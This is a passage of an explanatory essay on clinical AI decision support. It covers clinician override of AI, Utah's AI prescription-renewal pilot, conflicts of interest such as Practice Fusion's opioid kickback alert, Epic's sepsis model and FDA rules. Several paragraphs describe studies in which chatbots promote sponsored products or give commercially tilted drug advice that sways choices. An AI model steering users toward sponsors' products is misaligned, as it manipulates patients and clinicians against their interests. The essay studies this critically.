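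The adjustment can also count against the clinician. Suppose the clinician mostly cancels unnecessary tests but sometimes dismisses a correct warning of cancer, so that each error the clinician introduces does five times as much harm as each corrected error would have done. The break-even point then falls to 67%, and the clinician does more harm than good even with the AI that is right 90% of the time.

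A hospital could require a clinician's approval only for outputs where a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone. Clinicians would have more time for each of these checks and fewer chances to make routine outputs worse by changing them. This works only if the hospital can tell in advance which outputs are dangerous. A recommendation to send a patient home can look routine even when the patient is having a heart attack.

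### Trials in which people and AI did well together

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested 68 German students on three written cases. Students who could use ChatGPT-4o chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who had only conventional resources such as websites. ChatGPT alone scored 71.6%, less than the students who could use it scored.

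We can calculate c and d from their published counts. The students were right on 14 of ChatGPT's 29 wrong diagnoses (c = 0.48) and wrong on 8 of its 73 correct ones (d = 0.11). The break-even point is about 81%, well above ChatGPT's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, students with the same c and d would have lowered accuracy to about 85%.

Of ChatGPT's 29 errors, 28 came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. It usually diagnosed juvenile arthritis instead. Before seeing its answer, 25 of the 34 students had diagnosed her correctly; afterwards, 18 did. On the other two cases, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68, and the students using it were right 61 times. The students would have done better to ignore ChatGPT on her case and copy it on the other two, but they had no way to know that in advance.

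In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without help from Google's AMIE. Specialists who did not know which assessments had AI help found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists described eight cases in which AMIE made statements the evidence did not support. It often corrected itself when they challenged it. In one case it reported an abnormality of the heart muscle, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist asked about it.

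This is good evidence that AMIE helps cardiologists, as Emanuel and colleagues would expect, but much weaker evidence that cardiologists improve on AMIE. The randomised comparison was between cardiologists with and without AMIE, and the cardiologists could report only the hallucinations they noticed.

People may add more when the task is writing than when it is choosing an answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. About 85% of ratings for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input also improved AI models' answers to complex diagnostic cases.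 *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from human-AI teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA wants physicians to keep oversight of clinical AI. It says the policies its delegates adopted in June 2026 treat AI as an assistive tool, not "an autonomous decision-maker". Under a standing policy, reproduced in the AMA Private Practice Physicians Section's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), medical decisions should, with few exceptions, involve a "qualified human" who can intervene or override the AI. That person must be a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should step in.

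The policy allows for some autonomous AI, since it says that developers of such systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures. The resolution that reproduces the policy is more restrictive, proposing model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

The framework the AMA published in August states that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It says physicians should help decide which responsibilities stay with them and which can safely be taken on by technology, patients or other staff. But it holds that patients will continue to need physicians' judgement and accountability, and that physicians must preserve enough independent expertise to provide them.

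John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, rejected the *JAMA* argument more directly. He told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he also criticised the evidence because many of the studies were simulations or unblinded. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his prediction concerns the next four years.

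Whyte's criticism of the evidence is sound for today's decisions, but it does not show that physicians should keep the last word if better trials favour AI. The AMA's definition of a qualified human has a similar weakness. It ensures that the reviewer could do the task alone, but the reviewer might still introduce more errors than they correct in the AI's work.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

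A recommendation can be medically correct and still be wrong for the patient. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports the argument of two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Suppose an AI recommends chemotherapy for a woman of 88 who would rather have a few good months at home than a longer life in and out of hospital. A doctor who overrides the AI has not made a mistake, but a study that scored decisions against guidelines would count the override as a spoiled output and so overstate d.

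One reply is that these values belong to the patient, not the doctor. An AI can ask the patient what matters most, and the patient has the last word because they can refuse its recommendation. But many sick people find it hard to refuse a recommendation, or do not know that they can, and a doctor who knows them can help.

Doctors may also have facts that the AI lacks. In the cardiology trial, AMIE attributed two conflicting measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping to an error in one of them. The cardiologists checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. Better access to records would solve that problem but would not supply facts that nobody writes down, such as a patient's admission that he cannot afford his tablets. Even then, instead of overriding the AI, the doctor could give it the missing fact and ask for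 a new recommendation.

Patients must also consent to treatment, which requires understanding their options. AI may be able to explain these well, but patients also need to know that no clinician will review the decision, and to have a realistic way to request a review. They have little choice but to agree to use the AI if the alternative is a four-month wait. The AMA's standing policy would let patients request an additional review by a licensed clinician when AI affects their care.

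Parsons and Rodman rely mainly on accountability. They argue that a clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A company can pay compensation and correct its software, which may protect future patients better than disciplining one doctor would. But it has no medical licence to lose, and the patient cannot sit down with it and ask what went wrong. UVA Research News also quotes their condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision, so their argument does not cover a doctor who approves 60 outputs with one click.

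Wachter compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also did many other things for residents. Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure indicates the room for improvement, but not how many of the mistakes AI would avoid. The doorman comparison also proves less than either side suggests about who should have the last word, because a doctor can break bad news, comfort a family and help a patient choose without the power to change the AI's diagnosis.

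### Authority task by task

Hospitals and regulators could decide who has the last word on each task, because no single rule suits both a routine prescription and a decision about chemotherapy. They could revise those decisions as the evidence changes.

| What the evidence shows | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the AI on local patients, or it is below the break-even point | The clinician, in every case |
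| The AI is above the break-even point when it is confident | The AI in those cases, the clinician in the rest |
| The AI is above the break-even point, but some errors could be fatal | The AI, with a clinician's approval for the dangerous outputs |
| The best choice depends on the patient's goals | The patient and clinician, with the AI's estimates as information |

Rajpurkar's proposal for chest X-rays follows the second row. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and radiologists would read the rest. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that dividing the work tends to go better. Before adopting the proposal, a hospital would have to check that the AI's confidence is justified.

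Clinicians can keep the power to intervene even if they no longer have to review every output. A clinician who learns of information the AI lacked, or whose patient objects, should be able to stop the AI's plan at once. Overrides on those grounds are more likely to be right than overrides based on a general distrust of software, so d should stay low. When a clinician has no new information but disagrees with a tool that has proved more accurate, the hospital could ask for a second opinion. That would reduce the clinician's authority to override, and only strong local evidence would justify it.

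The law often prevents AI from acting without a clinician. California's AB 1979, for example, will ban AI from performing licensed work independently. But a federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. Utah has gone further and agreed not to enforce part of its law against one company.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can renew a drug for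 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The AI may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Healthesystems says the pilot reduces physicians' review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then a third phase begins. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

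In August 2026, Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every recommendation, although it is widely known as an example of autonomous prescribing. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations.

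At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests. It is unclear how many of these would have harmed anyone, since some physicians may have been too cautious. Physicians may also have approved some unsafe renewals because the AI had recommended them. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

State licensing officials complained that the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state answered that physicians review every recommendation during the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The state can't give the same answer about the second phase, when a patient may have taken the drug before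 a physician looks at the decision.

Missing facts are a particular concern with renewals. For example, a patient may not mention a recent kidney test showing that a drug is unsafe for them. In its *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) of 6 May, the state office that runs the pilot considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. It compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is reasonable because delays also harm patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

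Physicians' agreement with the AI is a weak basis for moving to the second phase. Utah could have independent physicians judge a sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. It could also compare how often patients miss doses or need hospital care with and without the AI. It could then end advance review only for those of the 192 drugs on which the AI does at least as well as physicians.

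## Conflicts of interest in decision support

The physicians who check Doctronic's renewals in Utah work for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in the pilot reaching its next phase. They have a conflict of interest even if they judge every request honestly. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson defined such a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. This became the standard definition in medicine. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, adapted it in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, whose version requires only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence.

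The secondary interest is often legitimate, since doctors have to earn a living and software companies have to sell their products. Both works judge a conflict by how likely it is to distort a decision and how much harm would follow. Distortion becomes more likely with more money, a closer relationship and more freedom to decide. The harm grows with the number of people affected, and is harder to prevent if nobody else checks the decision. A drug company creates a small conflict when it buys one doctor lunch, and a much larger one when it pays for an alert that thousands of doctors will see.

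### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A model is biased if its errors consistently favour or harm some group or choice, and this can happen even if nobody planned to profit from it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a tool from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, that was meant to find patients who needed extra care. The tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally at-risk white patients because it predicted health costs, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients. The choice of what to predict explains the error, whatever Optum's financial interests were.

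A conflict of interest does not prove bias, nor does it prove misconduct, which requires evidence that someone broke a rule. As Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) write in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, "affiliation is not intent". They found no direct evidence that health chatbots steer patients towards their owners' services, and they cite a study in which language models' answers were less commercially biased than search results. But a contract or a list of shareholders is enough to reveal a conflict, so a hospital can act on it before anyone has proved harm.

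### Why an override may not correct a tilted tool

Suppose two blood thinners are equally suitable for 1,000 patients, and a tool whose developer takes money from one drug's maker recommends that drug to 650 of them. A neutral tool would recommend it to about 500. A doctor who checks any one of these recommendations will find a suitable drug and no reason to override it. The extra 150 prescriptions show up only in the totals for all 1,000 patients, and the totals don't identify which patients would otherwise have received the other drug.

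Authority to override AI protects patients from mistakes that a clinician can recognise in a single case. It protects them much less when several choices are reasonable and money affects which one the software puts first. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, found that models from different developers vary in how cautious their advice about drugs is, and that this advice changed what doctors prescribed. A patient or doctor who saw only one answer could not have detected the difference. These differences arose without anyone paying for them, but a sponsor could try to buy a similar bias.

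*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with shoppers, suggests that chatbots would be good at commercial promotion. Researchers randomly labelled one in five products as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When ordinary search results ranked sponsored products higher, people chose them 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. All four versions in which a chatbot promoted the products raised the share significantly, including one that only ranked them higher. The size of the effect depended on how the chatbot promoted them and how openly. Doctors have training and professional duties that shoppers lack, so the effect on prescribing could well be smaller.

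The software can also influence what happens after it gives advice. Wójcik and colleagues compare two chatbots that both tell a patient to see a clinician. One stops there, while the other offers one-click booking with an affiliated clinic and leaves the patient to search for alternatives. Both would score the same on a test that graded only the text.

### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic record system for free and earned money partly by selling drug companies alerts that appeared in it. In January 2020 it admitted taking a kickback from an opioid manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) sets out the admission but does not name the manufacturer. Reuters reported that it was Purdue Pharma, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

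The two companies began talking in 2013. They discussed screening patients for their risk of abusing opioids but dropped the idea. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public concern about addiction, and Practice Fusion offered an alert based on the manufacturer's "brand objectives". It would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than extended-release opioids but less profitable for the manufacturer. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

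The contract took effect in March 2016. The manufacturer agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the manufacturer's products. By then one of the manufacturer's marketing staff had edited the draft alert, asking for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved adding these drugs as a treatment option.

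The finished product had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of four or more. The third called for a follow-up plan and listed nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets.

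The menu listed extended-release opioids on an equal footing with the other treatments, even for patients with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. In the month the contract began, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release drugs if they did use opioids. The people designing the alert read this guideline and left its recommendations out. An opioid was a reasonable choice for some patients, and doctors were free to choose something else. But the alert looked like unbiased medical information, so doctors had little reason to suspect that a marketing department had helped to write it.

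The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and fired more than 230 million times. In its first five months it reached 97,000 healthcare providers. Providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The difference doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would also have seen it more often. A lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the programme in December 2016, but it continued for more than two years after that.

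Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* lists a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and a claim that the company had got its software certified by deception. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme, so the other claims remain allegations.

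### Who else has an interest

OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from journals and guidelines, is free to clinicians and earns most of its revenue from advertisements, often for drug and device companies. Nearly two-thirds of US doctors use it, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that the company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertisers this year and answered more than 42 million questions in a month. At that rate, advertisers pay roughly 80 cents to a dollar per question.

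Unlike with Practice Fusion, there is no evidence that advertisers change OpenEvidence's answers. Portfolio's *Három hónap alatt megduplázta értékét az orvosok ChatGPT-je* (2026) reports that the company sells banners, badges, images and other content. A company with this income might hesitate to do something its advertisers dislike, such as recommending a cheap generic drug more prominently. Doctors might not notice, because most of those NBC News interviewed said they open the cited sources only when an answer surprises them, according to SoylentNews.

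Advertising also widens access to decision support. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, points out that much American care takes place in small practices with no budget for expensive software. Nina Singh and Michelle Mello, who wrote a viewpoint on the subject, also accept that advertising gives access to clinicians whose institutions don't subscribe to such tools, according to Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine navigating advertising challenges and ethical standards*. Critics of advertising can have conflicts of interest too. EBSCO, whose *Are physicians easy prey* criticizes advertising in decision support, sells a rival tool by subscription.

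Hospitals can profit from the software they are supposed to judge. Mayo Clinic is an investor in OpenEvidence and has praised the tool's accuracy on five cases in a published study. Other hospital systems joined a funding round in September 2026, according to Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion*. The Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC invested in Abridge, a company whose software drafts notes of patient visits, and also introduced the software in its own clinics. A hospital in this position may know the product unusually well, but it loses money if it reports that the product is poor.

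An insurer keeps money when it refuses to pay for care. ProPublica's 2023 investigation of Cigna's PxDx system described an internal estimate that adding one test of the nervous system to PxDx would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and would save about $2.4 million. The denials could have been correct, because insurers do receive claims for unnecessary tests, but Cigna both designed the review and gained from each denial.

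Vendors also try to win over the people who choose software. In 2021 athenahealth, a US health records company, paid $18.25 million to settle allegations, including that it gave customers and potential customers free trips to sporting events such as the Masters golf tournament. The settlement did not establish liability. A doctor on a purchasing committee who accepts such a trip, or a consulting fee, may sincerely believe that it did not affect their choice. The other members cannot tell whether it did, and may not know about it.

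Some of the people arguing about how much power clinicians should keep also have large interests in the outcome, including two of the four who wrote the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI. *Medical Economics* reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online care with the help of AI, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay cites the performance of OpenAI's o3 as evidence, and both companies could gain if regulators let AI treat patients without a physician's approval.

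These interests are a good reason to check the essay's evidence closely, but they do not refute it. Much of the essay's case that physicians can worsen AI's results rests on other people's published meta-analyses, which anyone can examine. The AMA deserves the same scrutiny because its members' incomes depend partly on physicians keeping these tasks. It also has a partnership with OpenEvidence, according to Mint.

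### What people have to disclose

Open Payments is a public US database of what drug and device companies pay doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. It also lists doctors' ownership stakes in these companies. A software developer has to report only if it makes a medical device that needs FDA clearance or approval and that Medicare or a similar programme pays for. The maker of a thyroid ultrasound tool may have to report a consulting fee it pays an endocrinologist, while the maker of a chatbot that the device rules don't cover does not. The database would not have exposed the Practice Fusion scheme, because companies do not have to report what they pay to a software company.

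Medical journals mostly rely on authors to report their own interests. The standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks about support for the work and about financial relationships in the previous three years that relate to its subject. Readers of a journal article can see the answers, but doctors who use a tool based on the article will probably never see them.

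Clinicians may not be told who funded the tools they use. US federal certification rules issued in 2024 required health record systems to show users certain facts about the decision support supplied with them, including who funded its development. The requirements did not cover separate apps that doctors open on their phones, and in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing them. In California, lawmakers cut "funding source" from the notice that clinicians would have received under AB 2575, and the governor vetoed the bill months later.

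### When disclosure backfires

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the participants whose advisers earned more for high estimates knew about this incentive.

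| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for those who didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the larger discount was not enough. Participants who knew about the conflict made less accurate estimates and earned less money than those who didn't. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that others felt entitled to give biased advice because they had given a warning. They found similar effects in experiments with house prices, published in 2011.

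Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but were more likely to follow the advice. Refusing the advice would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

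Expert readers may not react to disclosures of conflicts of interest. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some peer reviewers received the authors' disclosures and others did not. The two groups gave the papers similar ratings. The reviewers who saw the disclosures may have judged correctly that the papers were sound, or they may not have known how much to lower their ratings.

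Disclosure works better on people who can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the arrangement that created it. This suggests that a hospital should ask about conflicts before it signs a contract, when a developer can still drop a sponsor and the committee can still choose another product. A busy doctor reading small print under an alert has no comparable choice and would have to guess the direction and size of the bias, as participants in the coin experiment did.

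### Stronger controls

Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the decision. It suits a purchasing committee because other members can take over. The person has to leave before the discussion, since someone who argues for a product and then abstains from the vote may already have decided the result. Recusal does not work when the hospital itself owns shares in the developer, because everyone on the committee works for the owner. Such a hospital needs either to have outsiders make the decision or to sell its shares.

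If hospitals or a public body pay for a tool, its developer does not need drug advertisers, which removes that conflict of interest. The cost then falls on the users, and small clinics may lose access. Developers funded by subscription still have to please their customers, and an insurer buying a review tool may prefer one that denies more claims.

Banning payment for recommendations is a narrower measure, because companies may still advertise. The US Anti-Kickback Statute already makes it a crime to knowingly take payment for recommending something that a federal health programme may pay for. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee was warned that sponsored money that influenced clinical decisions had legal implications, unlike a marketing banner. The company also understood that it could not lawfully sell alerts on the basis of a sponsor's expected profits, and did so anyway. A ban lets prosecutors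 punish such schemes once they find them, but finding this one took years.

Singh and Mello therefore propose rules for the advertisements themselves. Tools would label them and separate them clearly from clinical answers, health systems and professional bodies would oversee them, and companies would face strict limits on targeting them to specific questions. The limits on targeting matter most because a doctor who has just asked which drug to give for an irregular heartbeat is about to choose one, and a targeted advertisement would promote one of the options at that moment. Medical journals have a similar rule against placing an advertisement beside an article about the same product.

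These rules would do little if a sponsor influenced the answer itself. Users may be able to counter some of that influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of twelve language models outside medicine, found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. A doctor could easily ask for a similar table comparing drugs. However, this helps only users who think to ask, and the study treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs a policy response.

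Outside review of an alert's content would probably have stopped the Practice Fusion scheme. A pain specialist with no tie to either company could have compared the menu with the new federal guideline and seen that extended-release opioids should not be listed alongside physical therapy. The reviewer would not have needed the companies' emails or any proof of their motives. Practice Fusion's settlement now requires an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before doctors see it. The U.S. Department of Justice also credited the company with separating its clinical work from its commercial work.

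Reviewers can read a nine-item menu, but not the millions of answers a chatbot gives each month. They would have to test the chatbot in bulk, for example by asking about hundreds of similar patients and counting how often each company's drug comes first. They would also have to repeat the test after updates, and would need funding that does not depend on the developer's approval.

### A disclosure form for a purchasing committee

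A disclosure is more useful if each answer leads to a decision. Suppose a hospital is considering the thyroid ultrasound tool. The developer, the hospital's finance office and each committee member answer the questions that concern them. The answers below are invented. A "no" requires no action, and the committee treats a missing answer as a "yes".

| Question | Answer | Action if the answer is yes |
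|---|---|---|
| Does anyone who funds the developer sell a test, drug or device that the tool could lead clinicians to use? | Yes, a maker of biopsy needles owns 12% | An outside specialist reviews the tool's thresholds and wording, and the hospital tracks how often clinicians use the product |
| Does the developer earn more when clinicians follow the output? | No | Refuse the tool unless the developer accepts a fixed fee |
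| Did a sponsor's sales or marketing staff help to design the content? | No | Refuse the tool |
| Does the tool show advertisements? | No | Require a version without them |
| Does the hospital own shares in the developer or receive money for using the tool? | Yes, its investment fund owns 3% | A panel from outside the hospital decides, and the hospital tells clinicians and patients about the stake |
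| Has a committee member or close relative received money, gifts or shares from the developer in the past three years? | Yes, the chair received $8,000 for consulting | The chair leaves before the discussion and someone else leads it |
| Did the developer pay for the supporting studies or for staff training? | Yes, for two of the three studies | The hospital tests the tool on its own patients before buying it |

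The contract should require the developer to report any change in its answers within 30 days, since the developer could take on a new sponsor after the purchase.

In this case the chair's recusal is not enough, because the hospital also owns shares, so the outside panel has to make the whole decision. If the hospital sold its 3% stake first, the committee could decide without its chair. The needle maker's stake does not rule out a purchase, but it gives the hospital a reason to check whether any extra biopsies find more cancers. Suppose that in the year before the purchase, doctors biopsied 300 of 1,000 nodules and found 30 cancers. The following year, with similar patients, they biopsy 380 and find 31. Each of the 80 extra biopsies may have looked reasonable to the endocrinologist who ordered it, but together they found only one more cancer, and the hospital should ask the developer to justify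 its threshold. If they had found 12 more, the needle maker would have profited just as much, but the tool might well have been worth buying.

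## Independent assessment of the tools

The developer of the thyroid tool in the example had paid for two of its three supporting studies, so the hospital's form called for a test on the hospital's own patients. Testing a tool on patients and at sites that were not involved in building it is called external validation. A developer can run an external validation itself, so a buyer also needs to know how independent the assessor is. That depends on who pays the assessor, who chooses the data, who can stop publication, and who acts on a bad result.

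A laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, because an unhappy developer can take its next product to another laboratory. Developers could instead pay a fixed fee in advance to a body that picks the laboratory.

Outside researchers may have no source of test scans other than the tool's developer, which can leave out the blurred ones. Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that companies hold much of the data on newer medical chatbots, so researchers will depend on what the companies choose to share.

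Contracts can also keep results from the people who need them. HealthDay (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes, which draft notes of patient visits, for possible use by the US veterans' health service. The software did worse than humans across five simulated visits. The researchers withheld the vendors' names for "contractual reasons", so a hospital choosing among those products could not tell from the results which ones to avoid.

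A published result protects patients only if someone has the power to fix the tool or switch it off, and uses that power. Independence does not guarantee that an assessor does good work, and a developer's own test can be accurate. Independence matters most to buyers who cannot check the work themselves.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before an outside team published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

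The Michigan team measured the model's discrimination, which is the probability that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The team found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already treated many of the flagged patients with sepsis promptly. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

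Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital. A different alert threshold would have changed the sensitivity and the number of alerts, but not the area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised that figure.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor little new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model performed close to chance when evaluated only on scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture.

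In 2022 Epic released an overhauled model that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The 2026 test of the second version by Wong, Currey and colleagues suggests this helped. At thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the share of false alarms was no higher than in the Michigan study. The two studies covered different hospitals and patients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

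The Michigan researchers chose the patients and published a result that Epic disputed, but they could not make any other hospital stop using the model.

### What the FDA checks

If software counts as a medical device, the FDA can require a review before it goes on sale. The developer normally pays for the tests and chooses the data, and the FDA can refuse the product. Software outside the device rules doesn't get this review. The FDA explains that Congress exempted some decision support software from those rules in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016.

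The hardest of the four conditions for the exemption is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. In guidance reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers do the following:

- state who should use the tool and for which patients
- list the information it needs
- describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm
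- show what the tool knows about the patient and what is missing

Nobody at the FDA has to check this description before doctors start using the tool.

Some software still does not meet the standard. The FDA's example is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or what led to the recommendation.

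The FDA first interpreted the four conditions in final guidance in 2022, which drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under that guidance, a tool that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. The January 2026 guidance introduced enforcement discretion for some of these tools. They are still legally devices, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

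| What the software does | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warns of an interaction between two drugs, and shows the basis | Not a device |
| Lists treatments from a guideline, and shows the basis | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history, when only one is appropriate | A device, but no enforcement |
| Predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking and test results | A device, but no enforcement |
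| Predicts the same events within 24 hours | A regulated device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | A regulated device |
| Analyses a thyroid ultrasound image | A regulated device |

The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the wording that made software for time-critical decisions fail the condition on recommendations. But the FDA kept urgency as a reason to fail the condition on independent review. A clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA expects automation bias to be worse under pressure.

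Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and the statute is the same. Goodman and Morgan expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without the FDA vetting that the earlier policy would probably have required. Both descriptions are fair. The amendment is narrow, but language models often give a single answer, so it could exempt a large and growing group of products from vetting. The amendment also leaves the developer to judge, at least at first, whether only one option was appropriate.

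The sepsis example shows that classifying software as a device does not guarantee a review. The FDA listed sepsis alerts as devices in 2022 as well, but Epic's first model had already spread through American hospitals without clearance.

### The federal rule on model cards

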